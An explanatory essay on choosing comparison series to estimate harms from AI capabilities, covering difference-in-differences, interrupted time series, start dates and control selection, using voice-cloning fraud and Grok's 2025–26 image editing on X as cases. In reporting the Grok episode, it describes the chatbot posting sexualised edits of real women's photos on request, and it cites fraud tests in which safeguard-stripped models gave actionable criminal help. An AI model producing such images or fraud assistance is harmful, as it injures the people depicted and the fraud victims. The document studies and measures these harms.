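# Choosing comparison outcomes when estimating the harms of an AI capability

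## Why a rise in harm after an AI release is not yet an estimate

The harm an AI capability has caused is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the capability. Police reports, complaint databases and security logs record the harm that occurred. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers estimate it from something they can observe, such as another type of crime, another country or another group of people. Economists and epidemiologists have long evaluated laws and health programmes this way. The practice is newer for AI, and many public claims about AI harms are made without any such comparison.

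One such claim came from SlashNext (2023), a company that sells protection against malicious messages. In a press release on 30 October 2023, it reported that phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, had increased by 1,265% since the fourth quarter of 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in that quarter, and SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, said the timing was "not a coincidence". The trade site Security Boulevard (2023) ran the story under a headline that said ChatGPT "led to" the increase. Two years later, *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper on a chatbot that strings scammers along, still included the figure in its references.

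SlashNext counted the threats it detected in email, mobile and browser channels between the fourth quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, an average of about 31,000 phishing attacks a day. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) noted that the company did not disclose how many messages it had scanned to find them. This matters because a firm that scans five times as many mailboxes will find roughly five times as much phishing even if the attackers change nothing. The count also starts in the quarter when ChatGPT was released, so it can't show whether phishing was already rising. SlashNext compared the count only with its own starting level, and not with other kinds of attack or with customers whom the new tools were less likely to affect.

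By contrast, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, reported that phishing fell notably in the second quarter of 2023 and then slowly climbed back to the levels of early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In the same passage, it discussed the decline of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses that phishers had favoured. The coalition and SlashNext measure different things, so this does not refute SlashNext's figure, but it is hard to reconcile with a nearly fourteenfold rise in phishing overall.

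The share of malicious emails generated by AI offers a rough check on the size of the claim. If ChatGPT had caused the whole increase, about 93% of the phishing emails at the end of the period would not have been sent without it. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by another email-security firm, Barracuda, and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, examined unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained detectors to recognise AI-generated text and measured the false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025 the AI-generated share had reached 51% for spam but only 14% for business email compromise, the targeted fraud in which someone asks, say, a finance officer for a wire transfer. SlashNext had classed 68% of its phishing emails as business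 email compromise.

If AI adds to business email compromise only by writing the messages, then at most 14% of those messages are extra, a rise of about 16% over what there would have been without AI. That is far below 1,265%, although it is not a firm limit. The researchers' estimate was conservative, Barracuda's customers are not SlashNext's, and AI may help attackers in ways that leave no trace in the text.

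The real addition could just as well be far below 16%. Barracuda concluded that attackers mostly use AI to refine their wording and perhaps their English, without changing their tactics. A fraudster who has a chatbot tidy up clumsy emails is sending AI-generated fraud, but would have sent the clumsy versions anyway.

### The missing number

What that fraudster would have done without the chatbot is a small piece of the counterfactual: the path that the target outcome would have followed had the capability not appeared. The target outcome is simply the harm whose change someone wants to explain. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, use a standard notation for this. Write Y(1) for the outcome with the capability and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect to be estimated is then

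effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0), among those the capability reached, after it reached them.

Economists call the average effect of a release on the people or places exposed to it the average treatment effect on the treated, a term borrowed from medicine. For those people or places, we can observe Y(1), the outcome with the release, but every method below has to estimate Y(0), the outcome they would have had without it.

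The usual obstacle is a confounder, something other than the capability that changes the target outcome at about the same time. A recession might push more people into fraud in the year of a release, or a publicity campaign might persuade more victims to come forward. Changes in detection and recording cause a similar problem, because they can raise or lower the recorded count when the amount of harm stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, but judged it uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale of attacks, since an observed rise could also come from improved detection.

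An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that software for cloning voices becomes cheap and easy to use in some country. Police there record impostor fraud, in which a caller pretends to be a relative or a bank official, and doorstep fraud, in which someone turns up in person to sell roof repairs that never happen. The average number of reports per month looks like this:

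| | Year before voice cloning | Year after | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor fraud | 1,000 | 1,500 | +500 | 50% |
| Doorstep fraud | 800 | 960 | +160 | 20% |

How many of the 1,500 monthly reports of impostor fraud are due to voice cloning?

### Before and after

The quickest answer is a plain before-and-after comparison:

effect = target after − target before.

This gives 500 extra reports a month. Accepting that figure means assuming that impostor fraud would have stayed at exactly 1,000 reports a month without voice cloning. SlashNext's percentage rests on the same assumption about phishing. The assumption can be reasonable, for instance when a series has been flat for years and nothing else of note has happened, but that would be unusual for fraud.

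### Projecting the past trend

An interrupted time series improves on this by using the target's own history. The researcher fits a trend to the period before the capability, extends it past the start date, and reads the departure from it as the effect. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. With 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, they estimated that admissions fell by 11% after the ban. The general form of the model is

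Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ.

Yₜ is the outcome at time t, T is the time since the series began, T₀ is the moment the intervention starts, and Xₜ is 0 before that moment and 1 after it. β₀ is the baseline level and β₁ the trend that was already under way. β₂ is the sudden jump when the intervention starts, and β₃ is the change in slope from then on. The tutorial first appeared with T where (T − T₀) now stands, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected it in a corrigendum. The slip is an easy one to copy. With plain T in the last term, β₂ no longer measures the jump at the start date whenever the slope changes too. (The smoking result survives, because that model had no slope term.)

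Suppose impostor fraud had been growing by 10 reports a month throughout the year before voice cloning. Carrying that trend forward gives an average of 1,120 reports a month for the following year, which lowers the estimate from 500 extra reports a month to 380.

The method works well when other influences, such as the age of the population, change slowly, because the old trend already includes them. It cannot by itself separate the effect of the intervention from that of an abrupt change that happens at the same time. In the Italian case, Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention a new blood test for heart damage, which hospitals had been adopting since 2000, and the possibility of a healthy-eating campaign. Researchers can include a confounder in the regression if it has been measured. Otherwise, Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend adding a control group or a control outcome that the intervention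 would not have affected. Researchers have also used the design to study cybercrime, where unmeasured events of this sort are common.

### Subtracting someone else's change

Difference-in-differences starts from that outside series. A comparison series is any series that stands in for what the target would have done without the capability, and the estimate is the change in the target minus the change in the comparison:

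effect = (target after − target before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call difference-in-differences arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning a way of estimating effects when nobody has assigned the treatment at random. The estimated counterfactual is the target's level before the capability plus the change in the comparison. The estimated effect is what happened minus that counterfactual. The crucial assumption, known as parallel trends, is that without the capability both series would have changed by the same amount. They need not start at the same level, so doorstep fraud can begin at 800 and impostor fraud at 1,000.

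In the example, doorstep fraud rose by 160 reports a month. Adding 160 to 1,000 gives an expected 1,160 reports of impostor fraud, so voice cloning accounts for 1,500 − 1,160 = 340 extra reports.

The comparison can also be made in percentages. Doorstep fraud grew by 20%. If impostor fraud had also grown by 20%, it would have reached 1,200 reports, which leaves 300 extra reports, or 25% more than expected. The same four numbers in the table therefore give two estimates, 340 and 300. The estimates differ because of the choice of scale, not because of an arithmetic error. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) points out that series that move in parallel on a logarithmic scale do not do so on the natural scale.

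Both figures are well below 500. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raised both kinds of fraud together, such as hard times or a new online form that made any fraud easier to report. It does not remove the effect of anything that affected only one kind. If phone companies began blocking spoofed numbers in the same year, impostor fraud would have fallen without voice cloning while doorstep fraud was unaffected, and 340 would be too low an estimate of the harm from voice cloning.

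### Where a comparison can come from

Doorstep fraud is a control outcome, meaning a different outcome measured in the same population. It is useful because the same police force records both crimes, among the same residents and in the same economy. But the comparison is imperfect because the crimes have different offenders and can rise or fall for different reasons.

A researcher could instead compare the same crime in different places, such as impostor fraud in one country and in another whose language the cloning software handles badly. This avoids comparing unlike crimes, but the two countries have separate police forces, banks and scandals, which could change fraud in one and not the other. For some harms, the comparison would be with another online platform rather than another country.

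The researcher could also compare groups of people within one country. Relatives of people who have hours of their own speech online are easier targets than relatives of people who have never posted a recording, because a voice cloner has more audio to work with. But people who post a lot may also use their phones differently, and may be more or less likely to report fraud.

Researchers can also combine several such series into a weighted average. The best choice depends on which confounders are most worrying and which series the capability did not affect.

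### Why AI is a hard case

Textbook examples of these methods tend to involve a policy that starts on a known date in some places but not yet in others. In the running example in Roth and colleagues, American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in different years, so a researcher can compare states that had expanded it with states that had not. AI developers seldom stagger their releases in this way. ChatGPT became available across most of the world at once, and a place that got it later, or never, is likely to be unusual in other respects.

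Gradual uptake also makes the harm harder to estimate. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise that an interrupted time series works best when the outcome responds quickly, or after a clearly defined lag. ChatGPT has a sharp release date, but criminals did not all start using it that week. In *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, Greenberg describes a continual increase in AI-generated spam from November 2022 to early 2024, and the majority that Barracuda reported came more than two years after the release. A researcher can model gradual uptake as a change of slope instead of a jump, but a gradual change in the slope of a crime series has many possible causes, and the longer it takes, the more there are. Trying several shapes and keeping whichever fits best also raises the odds of finding an effect in random noise. Lopez Bernal and colleagues tell researchers to choose the expected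 shape beforehand, based on what they know of the mechanism.

Uptake also varies between countries, which may help a little with the estimate. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But uptake is correlated with income and internet access, both of which affect fraud independently of AI.

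Probably the worst difficulty is that hardly anyone can see the use itself. Whether and when a state expanded Medicaid is public, but a fraudster can use a free AI tool anonymously, and the victim may never find out. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Of these, 22,364, or about 2%, concerned schemes referencing AI, with losses of more than $893 million. AI's effect could be smaller than that 2%, because some of those fraudsters would have found another way to rob the same people. It could also be larger, because some victims don't know that AI was used. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and someone who believes they spoke to their grandson has no reason to mention AI to the FBI.

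The comparison series also rarely shows whether AI was involved. Police files on doorstep fraud, for example, will seldom record whether someone used a cloned voice to phone ahead and vouch for the man at the door.

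## Defining the capability, the start date and the exposed outcomes

Whether doorstep fraud is a fair comparison for impostor fraud depends on how the capability is defined. If it is defined as "generative AI", the comparison is poor, because a bogus roofer can have a chatbot write his leaflets, invoices and website reviews, so AI may have increased doorstep fraud too. The comparison is better if the capability is "software that clones a voice from a short sample", which helps the roofer very little and burglars and shoplifters not at all. The two definitions differ in exposure, which is how far a capability could affect an outcome, a place or a group, given what it can do and who can use it. Almost every outcome is exposed to generative AI, but many are not exposed to voice cloning.

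Narrowing the capability to voice cloning makes chatbots a possible confounder, because they can also help an impostor, for instance by writing the script for the call. The ideal comparison would be a crime that chatbots help as much as they help phone impostors, but that cloned voices don't help at all. Impostor fraud by text message, where a stranger writes "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone", is closer to this ideal than doorstep fraud is, although the same gangs may move from texting to calling once they can clone voices.

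### From the model to the police file

Voice cloning can change the crime figures only if the software works, offenders can get it, they use it, their use of it harms victims, and someone reports the harm and records it in the right category. Each step needs its own evidence, and an outcome that looks exposed at one step may not be exposed at the next.

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen text models, asking for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating chief executives. They graded the answers from 1 to 6 for actionability, where 4 means material that a criminal could use at once. Overall, 88.5% of answers scored 2 or lower and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. Among models retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or higher. The results suggest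 that these frauds have fairly low exposure to advice from ordinary chatbots. The findings don't apply to cloned voices, because the tests left out audio, images and video, as the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* points out.

For voices, the relevant tests use listeners. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a study in which people recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. But such results apply only to the voices tested. For example, *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge cloned voices, covers 100 public figures who all speak American English, and its main set of clones comes from a single commercial system. To use a country with a less common language as an unexposed comparison, a researcher would have to test clones in that language.

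Access to a capability depends on release dates, prices and safeguards, and it can begin before a product launches. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2019 case in which criminals reportedly imitated the voice of a German energy executive and persuaded the head of a UK subsidiary to transfer about $240,000. One case doesn't show that ordinary fraudsters had the tools in 2019, but it does mean that researchers can't simply assume there was no voice cloning before it became cheap.

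The number of people with access to a capability is a poor guide to how much harm to expect from it, because usually far fewer people use it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) identified 1,526 public conversations in which Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, supplied a sexualised image of a person at a user's request. These came from 839 users, about 4% of those who requested images of any kind, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the conversations.

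About 81% of the people depicted in the same data were feminine-presenting, so women are heavily exposed as victims and men lightly exposed. Because men are also exposed, subtracting the change among men from the change among women would remove some of the harm from the estimate. The number of victims is also uncertain, because in 57 of the conversations the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and some of those images may have harmed nobody.

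The last consideration is how outcomes are reported and coded. The FBI's complaint centre first published a separate total for AI in its report for 2025, so there are no earlier totals to compare it with. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports $632 million in confirmed AI-assisted losses out of $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. The ordinary category, such as all investment scams or all impostor fraud, is a better target outcome, provided that its definition stayed the same.

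AI can also change the reports themselves. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found that the share of consumer complaints that a detector flagged as written or heavily edited by AI rose from 1.5%, the detector's false-alarm rate, to 15.3% by August 2023. If chatbots lead more victims to complain, recorded fraud will rise even if actual fraud doesn't. Doorstep fraud is a useful comparison as long as its victims are about as likely as victims of impostor fraud to get a chatbot's help with a complaint.

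### Three possible start dates

A researcher could date voice cloning from its release, from when it became good enough to fool a relative on the phone, or from when many offenders were using it. The release date is public and precise, so nobody can accuse the researcher of picking it to suit the crime figures, but early versions may have been too poor or too awkward to matter. The date when cloning could fool a relative fits the mechanism of harm better, but finding it requires a threshold and a test that resembles a real phone call. The date of widespread use is closest to the harm but is the hardest to establish.

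Dating a capability from its apparent consequences can also make the start date too late. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu, 2025) gives an example from research on capital punishment and juries, in which the researchers dated the reform to the first year with no recorded death sentences, while acknowledging that the law may have changed earlier. Dating voice cloning from the first police warnings would be a similar mistake, because police issue warnings after the fraud has started.

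A start date that is too late usually makes the harm look smaller. Suppose offenders were already cloning voices in the last six months of the "before" year, adding 100 reports of impostor fraud a month. Without cloning, that year would have averaged 950 reports a month instead of 1,000. Adding the 160 by which doorstep fraud rose gives an expected 1,110 reports a month for the following year. The real effect is therefore 390 reports a month, while the estimate with the wrong date was 340.

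Projecting the old trend makes this error worse, because early harm gets counted as ordinary growth that would have continued anyway. Impostor fraud grew by 10 reports a month in the year before the supposed start, and carrying that growth forward gave an effect of 380 reports. If early cloning caused all of that growth, fraud without cloning would have stayed at its first-month level of about 945 reports, and the real effect would be about 555.

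Setting the start date too early dilutes the estimated effect. If offenders didn't start using the software until six months after its release, an average monthly effect of 340 over the first year could mean six months at zero and six months at 680. The average is correct for that year, but it is only half the monthly harm from cloning after offenders began using it.

An early date can also inflate the estimate. Suppose the software came out in January, the police opened an online form for reporting phone fraud in March, and offenders started cloning voices in July. A researcher who uses January as the start date will attribute the extra reports from the form to voice cloning. Augustin and colleagues show that, even when the effect is the same for everyone, misdating can bias a standard difference-in-differences estimate in either direction, depending on the pattern of the errors.

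It helps to try more than one start date and report all the results. If the results differ, picking the largest is indefensible. *Generative artificial intelligence reshapes university students' sustainable use of academic information resources* used January 2023 as its main start date when testing whether AI had reduced the borrowing of printed books at a university. It repeated the analysis with March 2023, September 2023 and January 2025, and found no significant change with any of the four dates. The null result therefore does not depend on which of these dates is used, although the end of COVID restrictions at around the same time could still have hidden an effect.

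### Slow uptake, early reactions and overlapping releases

When uptake is gradual, no single start date is right. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects*, adapt the interrupted time series to this. In the notation used earlier, their model is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂F(T)Xₜ + β₃F(T)(T − T₀)Xₜ.

The new term, F(T), rises from 0 to 1 over a transition of L months. With steady uptake it equals (T − T₀)/L during the transition, so if L is 10, half of the immediate effect is present after five months. The weakness is that results can depend on the choice of L. When Zhang and colleagues applied the model to births at five Ethiopian health centres, before and after the government made deliveries free in July 2013, their estimate of the long-term effect was sensitive to the L they chose.

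When nothing else is known about the transition, they suggest choosing the L that fits the outcome best. This conflicts with the advice of Lopez Bernal and colleagues not to let the outcome data determine the shape of the effect. It is better to choose L from separate evidence of use. For example, AI-written consumer complaints surged three to four months after ChatGPT's release and levelled off in mid to late 2023. However, fraudsters may have taken up AI at a different pace from complainants, and Barracuda's figures show how much uptake can differ even between spam and business email compromise.

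People may also react before the official start. In the Indonesian case that Augustin and colleagues re-examine, schools were switching to computer-based exams meant to curb cheating, and some seem to have reduced cheating before they switched. The estimated share of such schools was about 15% in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019. Their early improvement was counted in the "before" period, which would make the switch look less effective than it was. Restrictions on AI tools can produce the opposite error. If users hurry to generate images before an announced ban, the days just before it look unusually bad, which makes the ban look more effective than it was.

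Effects are even harder to attribute when several events happen close together. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studies forums for fake sexual images around a new US law, with 28 April 2025 as the start date. One forum's "AI-generated" section had about 103 more posts a week than the comparison, but posts first dipped slightly until mid-June, then climbed steeply until mid-July. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest such forums, also shut down in 2025, and its users may have moved to other forums. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether the increase came from these users, a reaction to the law or better image generators.

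A regression can include a separate break for each event only if there are enough observations between them, as *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* notes for a programme to improve ambulance care. Monthly crime figures contain few or no observations between two AI releases in the same season. A comparison outcome that only one of the capabilities affects, such as fraud by text message, is then more useful than adding another break to the regression.

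### Grok's image editing on X

AI companies seldom switch a capability on and then restrict it within weeks, but this happened with Grok's image editing on X in the winter of 2025–26. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread. *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) gives the date when the editing feature was announced. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) and *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) cover what followed.

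| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Musk announces image and video editing in Grok |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 15 January | X announces measures to stop its Grok account from making intimate images of real people |

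Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from Grok in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold increase. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about three million sexualised images over eleven days, including images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this estimate came from a sample of 20,000 images, of which 12,995 were sexualised, scaled up to a total of 4.6 million. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, of about 6,700 an hour over a single day.

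The first two estimates work out to roughly 8,300 and 11,400 per hour. All three cover different dates and use different definitions of "sexualised", so a before-and-after study would have to use one definition throughout. The Center did not look at the original pictures or the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many of the images were edits of existing photographs, according to The Independent.

The fourteenfold increase mostly reflects the rush after Musk's post, so it is not an estimate of the effect of image editing. If the feature arrived on 24 December, it was already available for most of the nine days used as the baseline. Requests to undress people also began before that date. AI Forensics describes them as escalating throughout December, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 news report about Grok removing women's clothes on X. A baseline without such requests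 would have to predate spring 2025.

The end date has the same problem. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in about half of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January, and in under 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its new measures a day later. A study that used the announcement as the end date would count the fall as happening before the measures, and might conclude that they achieved little.

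With better dates, the episode would allow a stronger design than most AI releases do. Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention studies in which an intervention is introduced and later withdrawn, which lets researchers check whether the effect reverses. An unrelated trend is unlikely to rise and fall on the same schedule. The target outcome could be reports of fake sexual images on X, and the comparison outcome could be the same kind of report on a social network without a built-in image editor.

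Free users can also be compared with paying users, who kept the tool on X for about six days after free users lost it. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. But free users could subscribe, or use Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions did not cover. The comparison would therefore show the effect of removing a free and public tool, not of removing the capability.

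Malaysia and Indonesia imposed national blocks when their neighbours had not, so a study could also compare these countries, but only for the three days before X announced its wider measures. A block in Indonesia does not stop someone abroad from editing an Indonesian woman's photograph, so the study would have to sort images by where the requester lived rather than where the victim lived.

Other "nudify" tools are a weaker comparison. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes accounts on X that advertise them, and their customers could easily have switched to Grok when it was free and back when it wasn't. The comparison is even harder in Britain, where a law against creating or sharing such images came into force the same month, according to AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026). The public outcry may also have prompted more victims to report, in Britain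 and elsewhere.

No published study appears to have used the episode in any of these ways. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data on 19 February, five weeks after X's announcement, and had no comparison series. They found that about 3% of image conversations produced a sexualised image on request. This figure is not comparable with AI Forensics' figure of one half, which counted any picture of a person in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for. Lack of data may be one reason no such study has been published. Marsh reports that in 2025 X refused a request for research data from AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group.

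### When a comparison expires

A sound comparison can become useless within a few years as models get better at tasks they used to do badly. In early 2023, a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, could reasonably use mathematics forums as a comparison that AI had barely affected, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. By 2026, AI was proving major theorems, and a student stuck on an integral had as much reason to ask a chatbot as a programmer with a bug.

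Suppose that AI reduces the number of questions on a programming forum by 30% in both 2023 and 2026. It has no effect on a mathematics forum in 2023 but reduces its questions by 20% in 2026. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of 30 percentage points in 2023 and 10 in 2026. The estimate falls because AI has begun to affect the mathematics forum, not because its effect on the programming forum has shrunk. The mathematics forum is therefore a good comparison for 2023 but not for 2026.

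A comparison's expiry date, like its start date, depends on the whole path from the model to the recorded outcome. Test results give the earliest date the comparison might fail, and evidence of use shows whether it has. A careful researcher would test current models on the comparison's own task at regular intervals and decide beforehand what score ends the study. A comparison that relies on a chatbot's refusals could also expire as soon as someone publishes a version that doesn't refuse. In the AI Security Institute's fraud tests, models without safeguards were consistently more helpful to criminals, while newer and larger models were not.

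A country whose language voice-cloning software handles badly stops being an unexposed comparison once developers add the language and local offenders start using the software. After that, it may still be useful as a second exposed country with a later start date.

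## Conditions a comparison must meet

A comparison that chatbots have begun to affect, such as the mathematics forum, can make their effect look too small. Other faults make it look too large. A little algebra shows the direction of each error.

The recorded change in impostor fraud has three parts: the effect of voice cloning, the real change that would have happened anyway (the untreated change), and any change in the count that comes only from how victims report the crime and how police record it (the measurement change). The recorded change in doorstep fraud has the same three parts. Difference-in-differences subtracts one total from the other, so

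estimate = effect on the target − effect on the comparison + difference in untreated changes + difference in measurement changes,

where each difference is the target's change minus the comparison's. This is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any pair of series, good or bad. The estimate is sure to equal the effect on the target if the comparison meets four conditions:

1. The capability does not affect the comparison directly.
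2. The capability does not move activity between the comparison and the target.
3. The same outside shocks affect both series, and by the same amount.
4. Reporting and recording stay the same throughout, or change equally for both.

Errors can also cancel out by luck, but a researcher would have no way of knowing that they had.

Bottomley, Scott and Isham (2019), in *Analysing Interrupted Time Series with a Control*, write the ideal case as two equations, one for the target Y and one for the comparison C:

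Yₜ = α₁ + βXₜ + g(t) + error

Cₜ = α₂ + g(t) + error

Xₜ switches from 0 to 1 when the intervention starts, and β is the intervention's effect. g(t) is the combined effect of all the confounders. They don't need to be measured, because g(t) is the same in both equations and subtracting one equation from the other removes it. That leaves a constant gap between the series, α₁ − α₂, plus the effect β and random error.

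That g(t) is the same for both kinds of fraud is a strong assumption. A recession that raises each kind by 10% adds 100 reports a month to impostor fraud but only 80 to doorstep fraud. Subtracting the counts leaves 20 reports that voice cloning did not cause, while comparing percentage changes removes the recession's effect completely.

The condition on recording requires the share of each crime that victims report to stay the same over time, but the two shares can differ. The percentage changes are still correct if victims consistently report one impostor fraud in five and one doorstep fraud in ten. If one rate changes, the estimate will be wrong. For example, if a new online form for phone fraud accounts for 100 of the 1,500 monthly reports of impostor fraud, then voice cloning added 200 reports, not the 300 that the percentage comparison gave.

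### When the capability changes the comparison

Contamination is a direct effect of the capability on the comparison series. *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies of public health* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) gives the example of people in the control population who hear about the behaviour a campaign promotes and adopt it too. Substitution occurs when the capability causes activity to move between the comparison and the target. For example, a programme might discourage doctors from prescribing one drug, and a researcher might use a similar drug as the control. If doctors switch to the similar drug, its prescriptions rise because of the programme.

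Some doorstep fraudsters might switch to phoning with a cloned voice because it pays better, while others might use cloned voices to make their visits more convincing. The table shows the effects on the estimate as percentages.

| What voice cloning did to doorstep fraud | Doorstep fraud without it | Growth without it | Expected impostor fraud | True effect on impostor fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
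| Nothing | 960 | 20% | 1,200 | 300 (25%) |
| Drew away 40 cases a month | 1,000 | 25% | 1,250 | 250 (20%) |
| Added 80 cases a month | 880 | 10% | 1,100 | 400 (36%) |

The researcher sees the same four numbers in all three scenarios and reports 300 extra cases each time. If the researcher used counts instead of percentages, they would report 340, when the true effect would be 300 with the substitution and 420 with the contamination. A confidence interval would not reveal either error, because it covers only random variation.

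Substitution also means that the increase in one type of fraud can differ from the increase in fraud overall. If voice cloning added 250 impostor frauds a month and removed 40 doorstep frauds, the net increase was 210 a month. A bank that refunds victims of phone fraud would care about the 250, but someone estimating the harm to the public needs the 210.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to exclude any control that the intervention could affect indirectly. This is sensible for a drug programme, but it might leave nothing to compare with a general-purpose chatbot. Where some contamination is unavoidable, knowing its direction can still show whether an estimate is too low or too high. If voice cloning could only have added to doorstep fraud, and the other conditions hold, the estimate of 300 is a minimum, whereas if it could only have drawn fraudsters away, 300 is a maximum. A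 researcher who thinks both happened would need evidence on how readily these offenders switch crimes to tell which it is.

### Six types of control

Lopez Bernal and colleagues sort the controls that researchers have used into six types, with examples mostly from medicine and road safety.

| Type | Example of a control | Can rule out | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Canadian provinces that did not pass a cycle-helmet law | Events that affect both places | Events in one place only |
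| Characteristic | People aged 19–24, when Chile banned smoking in high schools | Events that affect both groups | An unusual trend that led the government to target one group |
| Behaviour | Doctors who had never prescribed a painkiller before its withdrawal | Events that affect both groups, which may be alike in most other ways | Differences that come from using a proxy for the behaviour |
| Historical cohort | The same population one and two years earlier, when a state restricted funding for inhaled drugs | Seasonal patterns and yearly events | Events unique to the year of the change |
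| Control outcome | Limb injuries, when Australia required cyclists to wear helmets | Many differences between populations, and events that affect both outcomes | Events that affect one outcome only |
| Control time period | Commuting hours, when Britain brought in breathalyser tests that mattered most on weekend evenings | Many differences between populations, and events that affect all hours alike | Events that affect only some hours |

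The helmet studies show how the choice of control changes the question. A helmet law might reduce head injuries because helmets protect heads, or because some people would rather give up cycling than wear one. Comparing provinces with and without a law can't distinguish these effects, since cycling would fall only in the provinces with the law. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing head injuries with limb injuries, because a drop in cycling would reduce both, while helmets don't protect limbs.

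But the people who gave up cycling did so because of the law, so they are part of its effect. Comparing provinces estimates the law's whole effect on head injuries, while comparing head injuries with limb injuries estimates roughly the effect of the helmets. The Canadian study, by Dennis and colleagues, used both approaches. According to the editorial *Bicycle helmets and the law* (*British Medical Journal*, 2013), the study modelled head injuries as a proportion of all cycling injuries and concluded that the effect of the laws on hospital admissions for head injuries "seems to have been minimal".

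A researcher studying voice cloning would face the same choice. If news stories about cloned voices make people stop answering calls from unknown numbers, all phone fraud falls. Comparing impostor fraud with fake prize calls would remove that fall from the estimate, while comparing it with impostor fraud in a country that had neither the software nor the news stories would leave it in. Either comparison can be right, but the researcher has to decide which effect to estimate before choosing between them.

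Behaviour controls are attractive for AI because the ideal comparison for a chatbot user is a very similar person who never uses one, but it is hard to identify such people. In a study of a tax on "alcopops" (sweet, ready-mixed alcoholic drinks), the researchers used age as a proxy for drinking them. They compared people aged 15–29 with people aged 30–49, because younger people tend to favour the drinks. But younger people may also earn less, so a tax could affect them more for that reason alone. A study that used age as a proxy for chatbot use would have similar problems.

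Comparison with a historical cohort could remove the effect of a Christmas peak in fraud, but not the effect of a bank scandal in the year that voice cloning arrived. A control time period is harder to apply to AI. It requires hours when the intervention is inactive, an outcome that responds quickly, and records precise enough to sort events by the hour. AI tools are available day and night. An outage would provide some inactive hours, but outages are short and would not affect criminals who run the software on their own computers.

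### Street lights in Birmingham

Many local authorities in England and Wales dimmed their street lights, changed the bulbs or switched the lights off for part of the night to save energy and money. The worry was that darker roads would lead to more casualties at night. Steinbach and colleagues (2015) studied the effects in 62 of these authorities in *The effect of reduced street lighting on road casualties and crime*. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used part of these data to show how to choose a control. They took casualties from crashes on minor roads in Birmingham and the neighbouring Black Country, where the changes began in 2010. For simplicity, they assumed that the lights changed across the whole region at once and that any effect was immediate.

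They started with a list of other things that could have changed the number of casualties. Road engineers might have altered junctions or added safety measures. The police, who fill in a form for every crash that injures someone, might also have changed how they collected the data, for instance after a reorganisation or a review of their coding. With this list in hand, they considered three controls:

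- **Another region.** Its engineers might have changed different roads at different times, and its police collected their data separately. This control could deal with neither problem.
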